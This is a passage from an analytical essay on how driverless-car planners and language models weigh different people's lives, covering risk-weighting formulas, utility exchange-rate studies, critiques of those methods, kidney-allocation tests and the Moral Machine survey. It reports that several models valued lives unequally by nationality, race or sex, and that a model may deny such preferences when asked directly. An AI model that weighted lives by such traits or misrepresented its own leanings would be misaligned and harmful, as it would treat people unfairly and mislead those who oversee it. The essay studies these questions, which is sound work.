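A planner that minimised only total risk would pass close to the cyclist. The other two terms reverse that choice, and the car accepts about 17% more total risk to spread it between two people who are better protected. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose each other. They do in this case, and the weights determine which principle prevails but give no reason why it should.

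Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence either. The worst harm term ignores probability, so at a γ of 1 it would be 0.6 for the first path and 0.35 for the second, while the other terms are a few thousandths. The planner would then accept a 20% chance of hitting the oncoming car to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, unless the limit on acceptable risk ruled that out. Someone who read only the weights would miss this, because the influence of the worst harm term depends mostly on γ.

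The responsibility term can give different weights to different people's lives. If the planner held the cyclist half responsible for the danger, the cyclist's risk would count half as much in the total risk term. The planner assigns responsibility to people who break traffic rules, and a small amount to every motor vehicle, depending on its mass. Conduct is not a personal characteristic, and Germany's Constitutional Court also distinguished hijackers from their passengers by their conduct.

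Children break traffic rules more often than adults because they understand the rules less well. A planner that can't recognise age would hold a six-year-old who runs after a ball as responsible as an adult who ignores a red light, and would therefore give the child's risk less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape a pursuer. An engineer could avoid these problems by applying the responsibility term only to motor vehicles, whose drivers have passed a test.

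### What the simulations found

The Munich researchers ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars because a collision hurts them more.

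The simulated crashes give weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, and there were few crashes to compare. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers could not test the responsibility term.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that such planners assess risk only from the car's perspective. When a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may track both vehicles' positions exactly while the other driver is unaware of it. The paper also says that the Munich planner ignores differences in severity. This second criticism seems mistaken, since the planner's harm formula gives the lighter vehicle the larger change in speed, but the blind-spot criticism is valid.

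One driverless car's planner can minimise the risk to the car, the risk to others or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, switching from minimising the car's own risk to minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger and reduced the risk to others little further. At a merge, the planner set to minimise the average took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car's movements and waited for a wider one when they could not.

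These results are promising for equal weighting because the car's occupants lose a little safety and other people gain more. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and in these simulations, too, nobody reacted to the car.

### Equal weights and unequal injuries

Even if it weights every life equally, a planner that minimises expected deaths steers towards whoever is more likely to survive. American crash data that Goodall quotes show that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. The planner would therefore steer towards the 20-year-old, the man and the sober driver.

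The two pedestrians in the discussion of German law had the same threefold difference in their chance of dying. The car must hit either a 30-year-old, who would have a 10% chance of dying, or a 75-year-old, who would have a 30% chance. As in the rescue example, the younger person would otherwise live another 50 years and the older person another 12. The table shows the average results of 100 such crashes.

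| Rule | Times it hits the 30-year-old | Deaths at 30 | Deaths at 75 | All deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Equal risk of death | 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 465 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 430 |
| Fewest life-years lost | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 360 |

The first rule always hits one person, and the last always hits the other. Saving life-years causes three times as many deaths as the first rule. To equalise the risk, the car must hit the 30-year-old three times as often as the 75-year-old, which causes five more deaths than the first rule.

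The Munich planner's inequality term would not produce the second row. If its harm model used these death rates, hitting the 30-year-old would give the lower total risk, the smaller gap between the two people and the lower worst harm, so all three terms would favour that choice every time. The inequality term measures inequality within one crash, whereas sharing the danger across many crashes requires the car to vary its choice.

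### Does predicting injury from age count as weighting?

The manufacturer's defence is that estimating who will die is different from weighting lives. This is hard to test, because the basic formula multiplies each person's estimated chance of death by their weight. Suppose one planner gives two pedestrians equal weights but estimates a 30% chance of death for the older one and 10% for the younger one. It makes the same choices as a planner that estimates 10% for both and gives the older one three times the weight, so an authority could not tell the two cars apart by testing them in simulation.

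The estimate still differs from the weight because it is a claim about bones and blood vessels that crash data can correct, whereas no data could show that a weight of 3 was wrong. But a car's estimate also depends on guessing the person's age. Hölzer (2025) writes in *Enter Technico* that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are present. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher, in a personal capacity.

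These limits on detection support the stricter reading of the European ban, under which a car ignores pedestrians' ages in an emergency. Ignoring age could lead to more deaths, as the table shows, but only if the car could have judged the ages correctly.

The requirement to consider vulnerability matters more in ordinary driving, where the car can usually protect one person without endangering another. If it slows down for an old man at a crossing, its passengers arrive a few seconds later and nobody takes on his risk. The ban concerns unavoidable risks to life, so it should not prevent this. The car can also use his walking speed to estimate how long he will be in the road, and respond to that without guessing his age.

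An engineer could satisfy both requirements by assuming that every pedestrian is as fragile as a 75-year-old. The car would slow down enough for the frailest person and treat all pedestrians alike. But it would overestimate the risk to younger pedestrians when it had to choose between hitting one of them and hitting someone in a vehicle. If a young pedestrian has a 10% chance of dying and a driver has a 15% chance, the planner will put the pedestrian's chance at 30% and hit the driver. Manufacturers could limit this error by using the cautious estimate to choose speeds and passing distances, and an average estimate once a collision is unavoidable.

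### Risk management and trolley problems

Most public discussion of driverless cars has been about versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Goodall wants engineers to treat the subject as risk management instead. A trolley problem has two options with certain results, whereas a real car has many options with uncertain results. For example, the car might swerve as far as a tunnel wall allows, which could avoid hitting a child in the road if the child also moves.

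More importantly, he argues that a planner distributes danger on every trip, not only in emergencies, as when a car keeps closer to small cars than to trucks. Risk management also produces a decision in every situation, and investigators can trace and correct its numbers after a crash.

Rules that rank road users in a strict order do worse on this test. Goodall discusses a design that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, vehicles second and objects third. If such a car were likely to hit another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing it instead of braking and having a minor crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes another planner that reduces collision risk for road users in order of priority. If the order is strict, even a tiny reduction in risk to the first group outweighs any danger to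 the next, which amounts to giving the first group infinite weight relative to the next.

Risk management has problems besides the unfair transfer of risk and the misuse of the VSL described earlier. Software might leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash. Over time it would hit more small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer, although nobody programmed it to consider income. Goodall borrows questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people at risk benefit from the risk and whether they had any say in it. A pedestrian can often answer no to both, even when the total risk is low.

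The method also leaves the hardest choice to the engineer. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, agrees with Goodall that a car makes a series of decisions under uncertainty, and argues that the ethical questions lie in the objectives its designers give it. The mathematics cannot give designers the right answer unless they already know it. The choice between the two pedestrians is a trolley problem with probabilities, and each row of that table is a possible objective. Goodall accepts that trolley problems are still useful for testing a rule, as his example of the helmeted motorcyclist shows.

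Hölzer would avoid most of these choices by making cars brake rather than swerve. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, R157, comes close to this. It allows a car to swerve only if doing so is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage, and causes no collision with anyone in the new path, even if hitting one person would save five.

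Braking is a good default because it usually reduces the harm in every outcome, but it still leaves the remaining danger with whoever is already in front. Suppose five people ahead would each have a 40% chance of dying after the car brakes, and one person to the side would have a 60% chance if it swerved. Braking leads to 2 expected deaths and swerving to 0.6, so swerving is better unless skids and further crashes add more than 1.4. Hölzer's argument depends on the car being unable to estimate that added risk, so it will weaken as prediction improves.

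### Deciding by lottery

The business ethicist Tobey Scharding argues that numbers alone cannot justify killing the smaller group, because deciding that way disrespects the humanity of the people in it. In *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021), Scharding proposes an algorithm that gives weight to each person's interest in surviving. It works like a lottery in which everyone at risk holds one ticket. With five people on one side and one on the other, the car has a 5/6 chance of sparing the five and a 1/6 chance of sparing the one.

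This answers part of Taurek's complaint, since the lone person keeps a one-in-six chance of being spared. Over 100 such crashes, about 167 people would die, 67 more than if the cars always spared the five. If the cars tossed a coin, about 300 would die.

In the earlier example, half of the ten million road users always cycle alone and the others travel in groups of five. If cars always spare the larger group, a cyclist's annual risk is 20 in a million and a group traveller's is zero. Under the lottery, both risks are about 17 in a million, so the cyclists' risk falls by about 3 in a million and the group travellers' rises by about 17. Most real people travel both ways, so the lottery would make them less safe.

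The lottery has a stronger case when the numbers are equal, because it adds no expected deaths if both people face the same harm. When the harms differ, giving each person one ticket can produce absurd results, such as usually protecting five people who each face a 1% chance of death over one who faces 90%. The natural fix is to give people tickets in proportion to what they stand to lose. For the two pedestrians, that means three tickets for the 75-year-old and one for the 30-year-old, which produces the equal-risk row of the table but again requires the car to have information about their ages.

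A lottery would also have to work with a planner that constantly recalculates. If the car held a new lottery at every time step, it might swerve left, then right, and hit both people, so it would have to draw once and keep to the result. Investigators would need a record of the draw to tell whether a crash resulted from chance or a software fault. These problems are solvable, and a random choice between equally dangerous paths seems better than always hitting the person on the left because of a rounding error. But using a lottery to choose between hitting five people and hitting one would lead to too many deaths.

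### What developers disclose about learned planners

All of this assumes a planner with written penalties, like those in Google's patent. Tesla has moved away from written rules. According to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, explained in October 2025 that Tesla uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving controls. Engineers train such a network on examples, so they don't have to write down a penalty for hitting a cyclist.

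Elluswamy argued that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Teslarati quotes him as saying that training on human data gives the system values "aligned with what humans value". This is plausible for choices like the puddle, which drivers face often. But deadly choices are much rarer in the training data, and Roff points out that a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of examples before it handles a situation well.

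People's driving also differs from their values. Goodall warned in 2014 that a driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, and that a network trained on such behaviour would learn to do the same. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers accept some risk to benefit others. Drivers can do both, and which habit a network learns may depend on whose driving the company selects for training.

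Tesla's published safety figures do not show how its software divides risk between passengers and other road users. Tesla's *Article 39* page, which supports its requests for exemptions from vehicle rules, reports nearly 2 billion miles of supervised driving in 2025. It says that emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often than in Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features on. Such overall figures could improve even if the remaining danger shifted from passengers to cyclists. Goodall feared that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers in a neural network, and that only long-term crash trends would reveal it.

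Engineers can bring back a written objective by training a network with rewards and penalties, because someone must then set the size of the penalty for each kind of crash. They can also check a learned planner's paths from outside. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging each path against the reasons of the people it affects.

An outside tester can also work out a network's implicit weights from its ordinary driving. Suppose moving 10 centimetres away from a cyclist lowers the cyclist's chance of death by 2 in a million and raises a van driver's by 3 in a million. If the network makes that move, and nothing else about the two paths differs, it weights the cyclist's risk at least 1.5 times as heavily as the driver's. The tester can find the ratio by changing the risks until the car stops moving over. This method needs good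 estimates of both risks, but it doesn't require crashes or access to the network's internal calculations.

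## The values language models appear to place on different lives

Researchers have to infer any implicit weights in a language model from its answers, much as a tester would infer a learned planner's weights from its driving. Answers are cheap to collect. In October 2025 a blogger spent about $20 comparing how OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to value the lives of people of 11 nationalities.

In the best-known result, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, treated one Japanese life as equal to about ten American lives. There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o favours some nationalities when it has to choose between them. The figure of ten is much less reliable, and it may not predict how the model behaves in real work.

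### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the method at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania. It has five steps:

1. The researchers write a list of outcomes, such as saving 100 people from Nigeria, or ten people from Japan, from a terminal illness.
2. They show the language model two outcomes at a time and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only "A" or "B". They put each question in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.
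3. They fit a statistical model that gives each outcome a mean utility, which measures how strongly the language model favours it, and a variance, which measures how much its answers fluctuate.
4. For each group of people, they draw a curve that relates the number of people saved to the utility.
5. They read off how many people in one group have the same utility as one person in another. This is the exchange rate.

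The third step uses a formula from the psychology of choice:

probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((mean of X − mean of Y) ÷ √(variance of X + variance of Y))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 99% for 2.3. The researchers adjust the means and variances until the formula matches the model's answers as closely as possible.

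The curve in the fourth step is logarithmic:

utility of saving N people = a × ln N + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person from the group, and a measures how much the language model responds to the number of people saved. Because of the logarithm, going from one person to two adds as much utility as going from 500 to 1,000.

Suppose a is 1 for two groups, and b is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. Saving one person from the first group has a utility of 2.3. To match it, the number saved from the second group must have a logarithm of 2.3, and that number is about 10. When a is the same for both groups, the general rule is:

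exchange rate = e^(difference in b ÷ a)

The exponential turns modest differences in utility into large ratios between lives. The table gives four invented cases, with a variance of 0.5 for every outcome. The last column shows how often the model would save one person from the favoured group over one person from the other.

| Difference in b | a | Exchange rate | Favoured group chosen, one against one |
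|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 75% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 99% |
| 2.3 | 0.5 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 0.23 | 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 59% |

Two of these models have an exchange rate of ten to one. One almost always saves the person from the favoured group, while the other does so only 59% of the time. The second model's rate is high because it barely responds to numbers. Even within a single group, it would choose ten people over one only 59% of the time. A high exchange rate can therefore result from a strong preference for a group or from weak sensitivity to the number of people at stake, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

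If a differs between the groups, the rate also changes with the number of lives. For example, if the utility of N people is ln N + 2.3 for one group and 1.2 × ln N for the other, one person in the first group has the same utility as about seven in the second, but 1,000 people in the first have the same utility as only about 2,150 in the second.

The paper reports that the logarithmic curve often fits very well, and it leaves out cases where it doesn't. Even so, its chart of exchange rates between named individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years, includes a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹. That is far more years than all humans have ever lived, so the curve must extend well beyond any choice a researcher could sensibly give a model.

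The answers are not random, however. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes of many kinds and looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

### Results by nationality, race and sex

GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country, from highest value to lowest, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

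In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) put the ratio between the top and bottom of that ranking at about 20 to one, then ran the original code on newer models. Most of these tests used the question about terminal illness, but the nationality figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano come from a version about deaths.

| Model | Race | Sex | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
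| GPT-5 | White lives at 1/20 of others | Women above men | Almost equal |
| GPT-5 Nano | South Asian lives at almost 100 times white lives | Women at 12 times men | Pakistanis at almost 50 times Americans |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | White lives far below others | Women above men | Highest only 33% above lowest |
| Kimi K2 | South Asian lives at 799 times white lives | Closer to equal | Nigerians at less than twice Americans |

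Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, equated one South Asian person with 18 white people. Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the only model with roughly equal rates for both race and sex. Arctotherium believes xAI did this deliberately but offers no direct evidence.

GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities was not typical. GPT-5 weighted nationalities almost equally, and one Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, ranked Americans first. Models from different companies and countries much more consistently placed a low value on white lives, which makes that result harder to attribute to an accident of one model's training.

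The size of the gap depended heavily on the unit. When asked about QALYs, Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people at about half the level of others, a much smaller gap than when asked about terminal illness. When asked about deaths, it ranked people from the Middle East below white people, though Arctotherium warns that many answers to the deaths question were unusable.

The name used for a group also affected its value. In a test of immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" the most of any group and "illegal aliens" the second least, although the two labels describe largely the same people. It valued one "undocumented immigrant" about 7,000 times as much as an agent of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, and would save one "illegal alien" over 100 ICE agents. On those figures, it could value the same person up to 70 times as much under the first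 label as under the second. This looks more like a reaction to the tone of a phrase than a valuation of people.

The fitted values for GPT-5 Nano show that an exchange rate can be a poor guide to a single choice. One American's death has a mean utility of −0.0264 and a variance of 0.2951, and one Pakistani's death has a mean of −0.0485 and a variance of 0.5696. By the formula, the model would prefer the American's death 51% of the time. Yet the same test produced an exchange rate of almost 50 Americans to one Pakistani, because the rate comes from curves fitted across many different numbers of deaths. Arctotherium describes the small models as less coherent, and GPT-5 Nano even preferred more Chinese deaths to fewer.

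### How the question changes the answer

In the standard question, the model chooses which state of the world it would prefer, without being told that the people in the other option will die. A critic who reran the experiment with the released code argued that a model could read the options as two pieces of news. News that doctors have cured malaria patients in Nigeria is plainly good, but the same news from the United States is more ambiguous because it suggests that malaria is spreading there. Someone could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerians more than Americans.

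The critic then reworded the question so that each option also stated who would die. The gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though they didn't disappear. Under the original wording, GPT-4o mini preferred receiving $30 to saving a person's life 68% of the time. When the $30 option also stated that the person would die, it chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time.

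*Utility Engineering*'s lead author answered several of these points. He could not reproduce the $30 result, and in his own trials the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. He argued that sums of money had little influence on the rates between nationalities because they were near the bottom of the final ranking, and that mentioning terminal illness should reveal little about a country because, unlike malaria, it occurs everywhere. He also said his team had tried several wordings, including one about people "who would otherwise die", and found similar rates.

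These are good answers to the malaria argument, but they don't explain why spelling out both sets of deaths shrank the gaps. If a rate changes greatly between two reasonable wordings, neither wording can be trusted to give the true rate. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, a 2026 replication of an earlier trolley-problem experiment, makes the same point about a simpler question. It varies the wording, for example by asking whether pulling the lever is permissible instead of whether the user should pull it, and concludes that no version gives special access to a model's underlying disposition.

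Reasoning seems to matter even more. The lead author reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. He likened the answers given without reasoning to people's quick reactions, and those given with it to considered judgments, but still thought the quick answers worth studying. Arctotherium tested every model without reasoning, because adding it would have cost about 100 times as much. The most lopsided figures therefore describe how models respond when they answer with a single letter. A company might still use a model that way to sort thousands of cases cheaply, but few people would want it to make life-or-death decisions like that.

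The third objection concerns the two-option format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare people from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale made the model favor one side, and its answers produced a ranking of countries. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so every country's average score was exactly 0.50.

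Defenders of forced choice reply that an indifferent model should produce an exchange rate of one. Such a model might always answer "A", but averaging over both orders of the options turns that habit into a 50% preference for each. GPT-4o's rates were far from one, so its forced choices do show a systematic leaning of some kind.

Both sides can be right, because a model that favors some people only when it isn't allowed to call a tie doesn't necessarily value their lives more. Someone forced to choose between two equally deserving strangers might always pick the one from the poorer country and still insist that both lives count the same. But tie-breaking can't explain a genuine exchange rate of ten to one, which would mean saving one Japanese person over nine Americans. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their result doesn't settle whether models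 have such a rate. A better test would let the model choose between saving one Japanese person, saving nine Americans and answering "no preference". Choosing the nine would show equal weighting, while tie-breaking could hardly explain a choice to save the one.

Forced choices can produce meaningful numbers on some subjects. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. The amount of income it would trade for a longer life was within 50% of the human figure. These results make it less plausible that a model's one-letter answers are always meaningless. The method resembles the surveys behind some VSL estimates and does not involve weighing one person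 against another.

### Whether the preferences affect a model's work

Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the preferences carry over to other settings. They asked models open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the utilities from each model's forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The two ways of asking therefore agree reasonably well, although the wording made it obvious that the fire was hypothetical.

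Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they appear to prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on nationalities, religions, animal species and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used to fit them, so consistent rankings also appear in models newer than those of 2024.

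The researchers then entered each model in imaginary writing competitions, with tasks such as essays and summaries of grant proposals. They told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, like saving 1,000 people from a certain country. Three language models compared pairs of texts without being shown the promised outcomes. If a model's preferences motivated it, it should have written better for outcomes it preferred.

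| Change to the prompt | How often the panel preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The others show that the models could produce differences in quality and that the panel could detect them. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead the models to write better essays than they did in a competition with nothing at stake, and letting them reason about the essays made no difference.

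This is good evidence that these models don't pursue the survival of favoured groups as a goal. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because an official can write equally good reports about everyone and still recommend the wrong people for help. Zhou and Ackerman cite a more direct test by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which found that models' advice about donations matched their stated preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman left the latest frontier models out of their own tests because of the cost.

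A researcher could measure the exchange rate in a more realistic task. Suppose an aid agency asks a model to choose between a clinic in Nigeria and one in the United States, each of which saves a life for $5,000. The researcher then raises the Nigerian clinic's cost per life until the model switches to the American one. A model that values the lives equally should switch as soon as that cost exceeds $5,000. If GPT-4o valued a Nigerian life at 20 times an American one, it would stay with the Nigerian clinic until the cost reached $100,000. The task should include the messy details of a real request, since a model may respond differently to a bare questionnaire than to a request that looks like real work.

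### Choosing between kidney patients

Almost nobody argues that nationality should affect who lives, but people disagree about age, health and family responsibilities. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with people on invented cases in which two patients need the same kidney. The cases leave out blood type, tissue matching and most of the other factors in a real allocation score, so the study tests moral rather than medical judgments.

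In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many relatives depended on them. Most models agreed with the human majority when only age or drinking differed, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants, while most people chose the one with more.

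The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across all the cases, 17% of human answers went against the majority's choice, while the models in the comparison went against their own usual choice in 0.2% to 6% of answers. Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to one patient and 40% to the other. If a thousand hospitals asked their own doctors, the second patient would get the kidney in some of them, but if they all asked the same model, that patient might almost never get it.

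The second experiment used eight kinds of patient, who were either 30 or 70, drank rarely or often, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but they sometimes chose a healthy older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who drank less. These models in effect gave one factor infinite weight relative to the rest, as do driverless cars that protect road users in a strict order. With finite weights, large enough differences in health and drinking could outweigh a difference in age.

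In the third experiment, when one patient was better placed on every factor, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the factors conflicted, most models often chose the patient most people rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. They also tended to treat a criminal record as decisive, whereas for people, having children at home or drinking less could outweigh it.

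The models' emphasis on added years is close to counting life-years, a rule with serious defenders. Their emphasis on working hours is harder to defend because it resembles the test of economic contribution that Britain's drug appraisers refused to adopt in 2014. A hospital that asked one of these models for advice might apply that test without anyone having chosen it.

Dickerson and colleagues also let participants toss a coin. People used this option in almost all the cases, but the models rarely did. Rewording it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. GPT-4o, by contrast, consistently chose "no preference" between countries. One explanation is that the models treat nationality as irrelevant when they can decline to choose, but treat age and drinking as proper reasons to choose.

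A hospital could check for unwanted weights with a paired test like the one that would suit driverless cars. It would give a model the same emergency notes many times, changing only the patient's race, sex or income, and compare how urgent the model rates each case. A difference would need an explanation but wouldn't always be a fault, because some of these traits affect the risk of particular diseases. The kidney cases avoid that complication by stating each patient's health, but that also means they can't show how a model would handle real notes.

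### Written principles

Companies increasingly use written principles to help train their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. An instruction in such a document to value everyone equally would make equal weighting an explicit rule. Its effect on the model's behavior would depend on whether the model can apply it to particular cases.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for principles in general. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other and gave them to twelve models from four companies. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. All five broke it in 9.7% of the requests on which they disagreed most,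 compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. The researchers traced many of these failures to principles in the Model Spec that conflicted or lacked detail.

Three language models assessed whether each reply complied with the Model Spec, and any two of them gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time.

Equal value would be open to similar disputes. It rules out trading ten Americans for one Japanese person, but it leaves open whether to count lives or life-years, and so whether to save one 30-year-old or two 75-year-olds. It also leaves open what a model should do when the numbers are the same and a user insists on an answer. A useful rule would have to list the characteristics that must never count, such as race and nationality, and specify how to treat age, disability and chances of survival. How to treat those three may depend on the task and the country. A model that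 helps to program a car for the European market should ignore a pedestrian's age when it weighs lives, while one that explains the American lung transplant score has to take age into account.

### Retraining a model towards a simulated assembly

Another approach is to change the preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues tried to move a model's utilities towards the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. They simulated the assembly by drawing up profiles of citizens from American census data, with details such as age, sex, income, job and ethnicity, and having language models answer as those citizens would. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the same answers.

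Before the training, the model's answers matched the assembly's majority on 41.7% of test questions, below the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards they matched on 79.6%. The training worked on questions the model had not seen, so the model had not just memorized answers. Its positions on American policies also moved away from the left-leaning cluster that the researchers had found in most models.

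The researchers illustrate the aim with a model that goes from valuing one American life as much as five Norwegian lives to valuing American and Norwegian lives equally. But the main text of the paper's first version doesn't report any exchange rates between lives after the training. A model could agree with the assembly on four out of five questions and still value lives very differently by nationality, especially if few of the questions were about nationality.

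The larger weakness is that language models played the citizens. If the models share a bias towards some groups, the assembly's results will reflect it while appearing to have public approval. In the first version of *Utility Engineering*, the simulated citizens discussed the questions and reached a consensus. The revised version describes only collecting their preferences, which is closer to an opinion poll than to an assembly.

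People's actual decisions are available for some questions. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on the kidney decisions of 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person and keeping ten for testing. The best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58% of the test decisions before training and 77% after. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, with the advantage that a hospital can read its rules.

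The training also taught the models to toss a coin roughly as often as people did, but not to recognize which choices people found hard. More than 60% of the models' coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and the models did not toss a coin in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

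## Who should choose the weights: the public, owners, makers or legislators

Dickerson and colleagues trained models on survey respondents' kidney decisions, so the models' weights came from the respondents. Letting the public choose the weights is appealing because the public bears the risk. Other writers would leave the choice to the machine's owner, its manufacturer, or a regulator or parliament.

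### Forty million choices

The largest attempt to learn what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill one group of one to five characters and spare another.

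The researchers varied nine factors together, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They had enough answers to estimate the effect of each factor separately. Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. If exactly one of the two groups survived each time, the young group lived about 74.5% of the time and the old group about 25.5%.

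The 0.49 figure doesn't show how much visitors favoured children over adults in general. They were only 0.15 more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the 0.49 comes from visitors being less willing to spare old people. Davies raised the same problem with surveys that compare a child with a 70-year-old.

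Awad and colleagues note that the preference for the young conflicts with rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission. They warn governments to expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, but they don't conclude that Germany should change the rule. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad has said that the experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences.

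The preferences also vary between countries. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries, scaled on each question from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest.

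| | Saving more lives | Saving the young | Saving people of higher status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that Japanese visitors had the weakest preference of any country for saving more people, not that they were indifferent to numbers. Still, a manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion would have to either program different tradeoff weights into cars sold in Mexico and China or impose a world average on both.

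The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues think the visitors resemble the internet users most interested in driverless cars. The website also showed them exactly who each character was and who would die, information no real car has.

### When people can choose equal treatment

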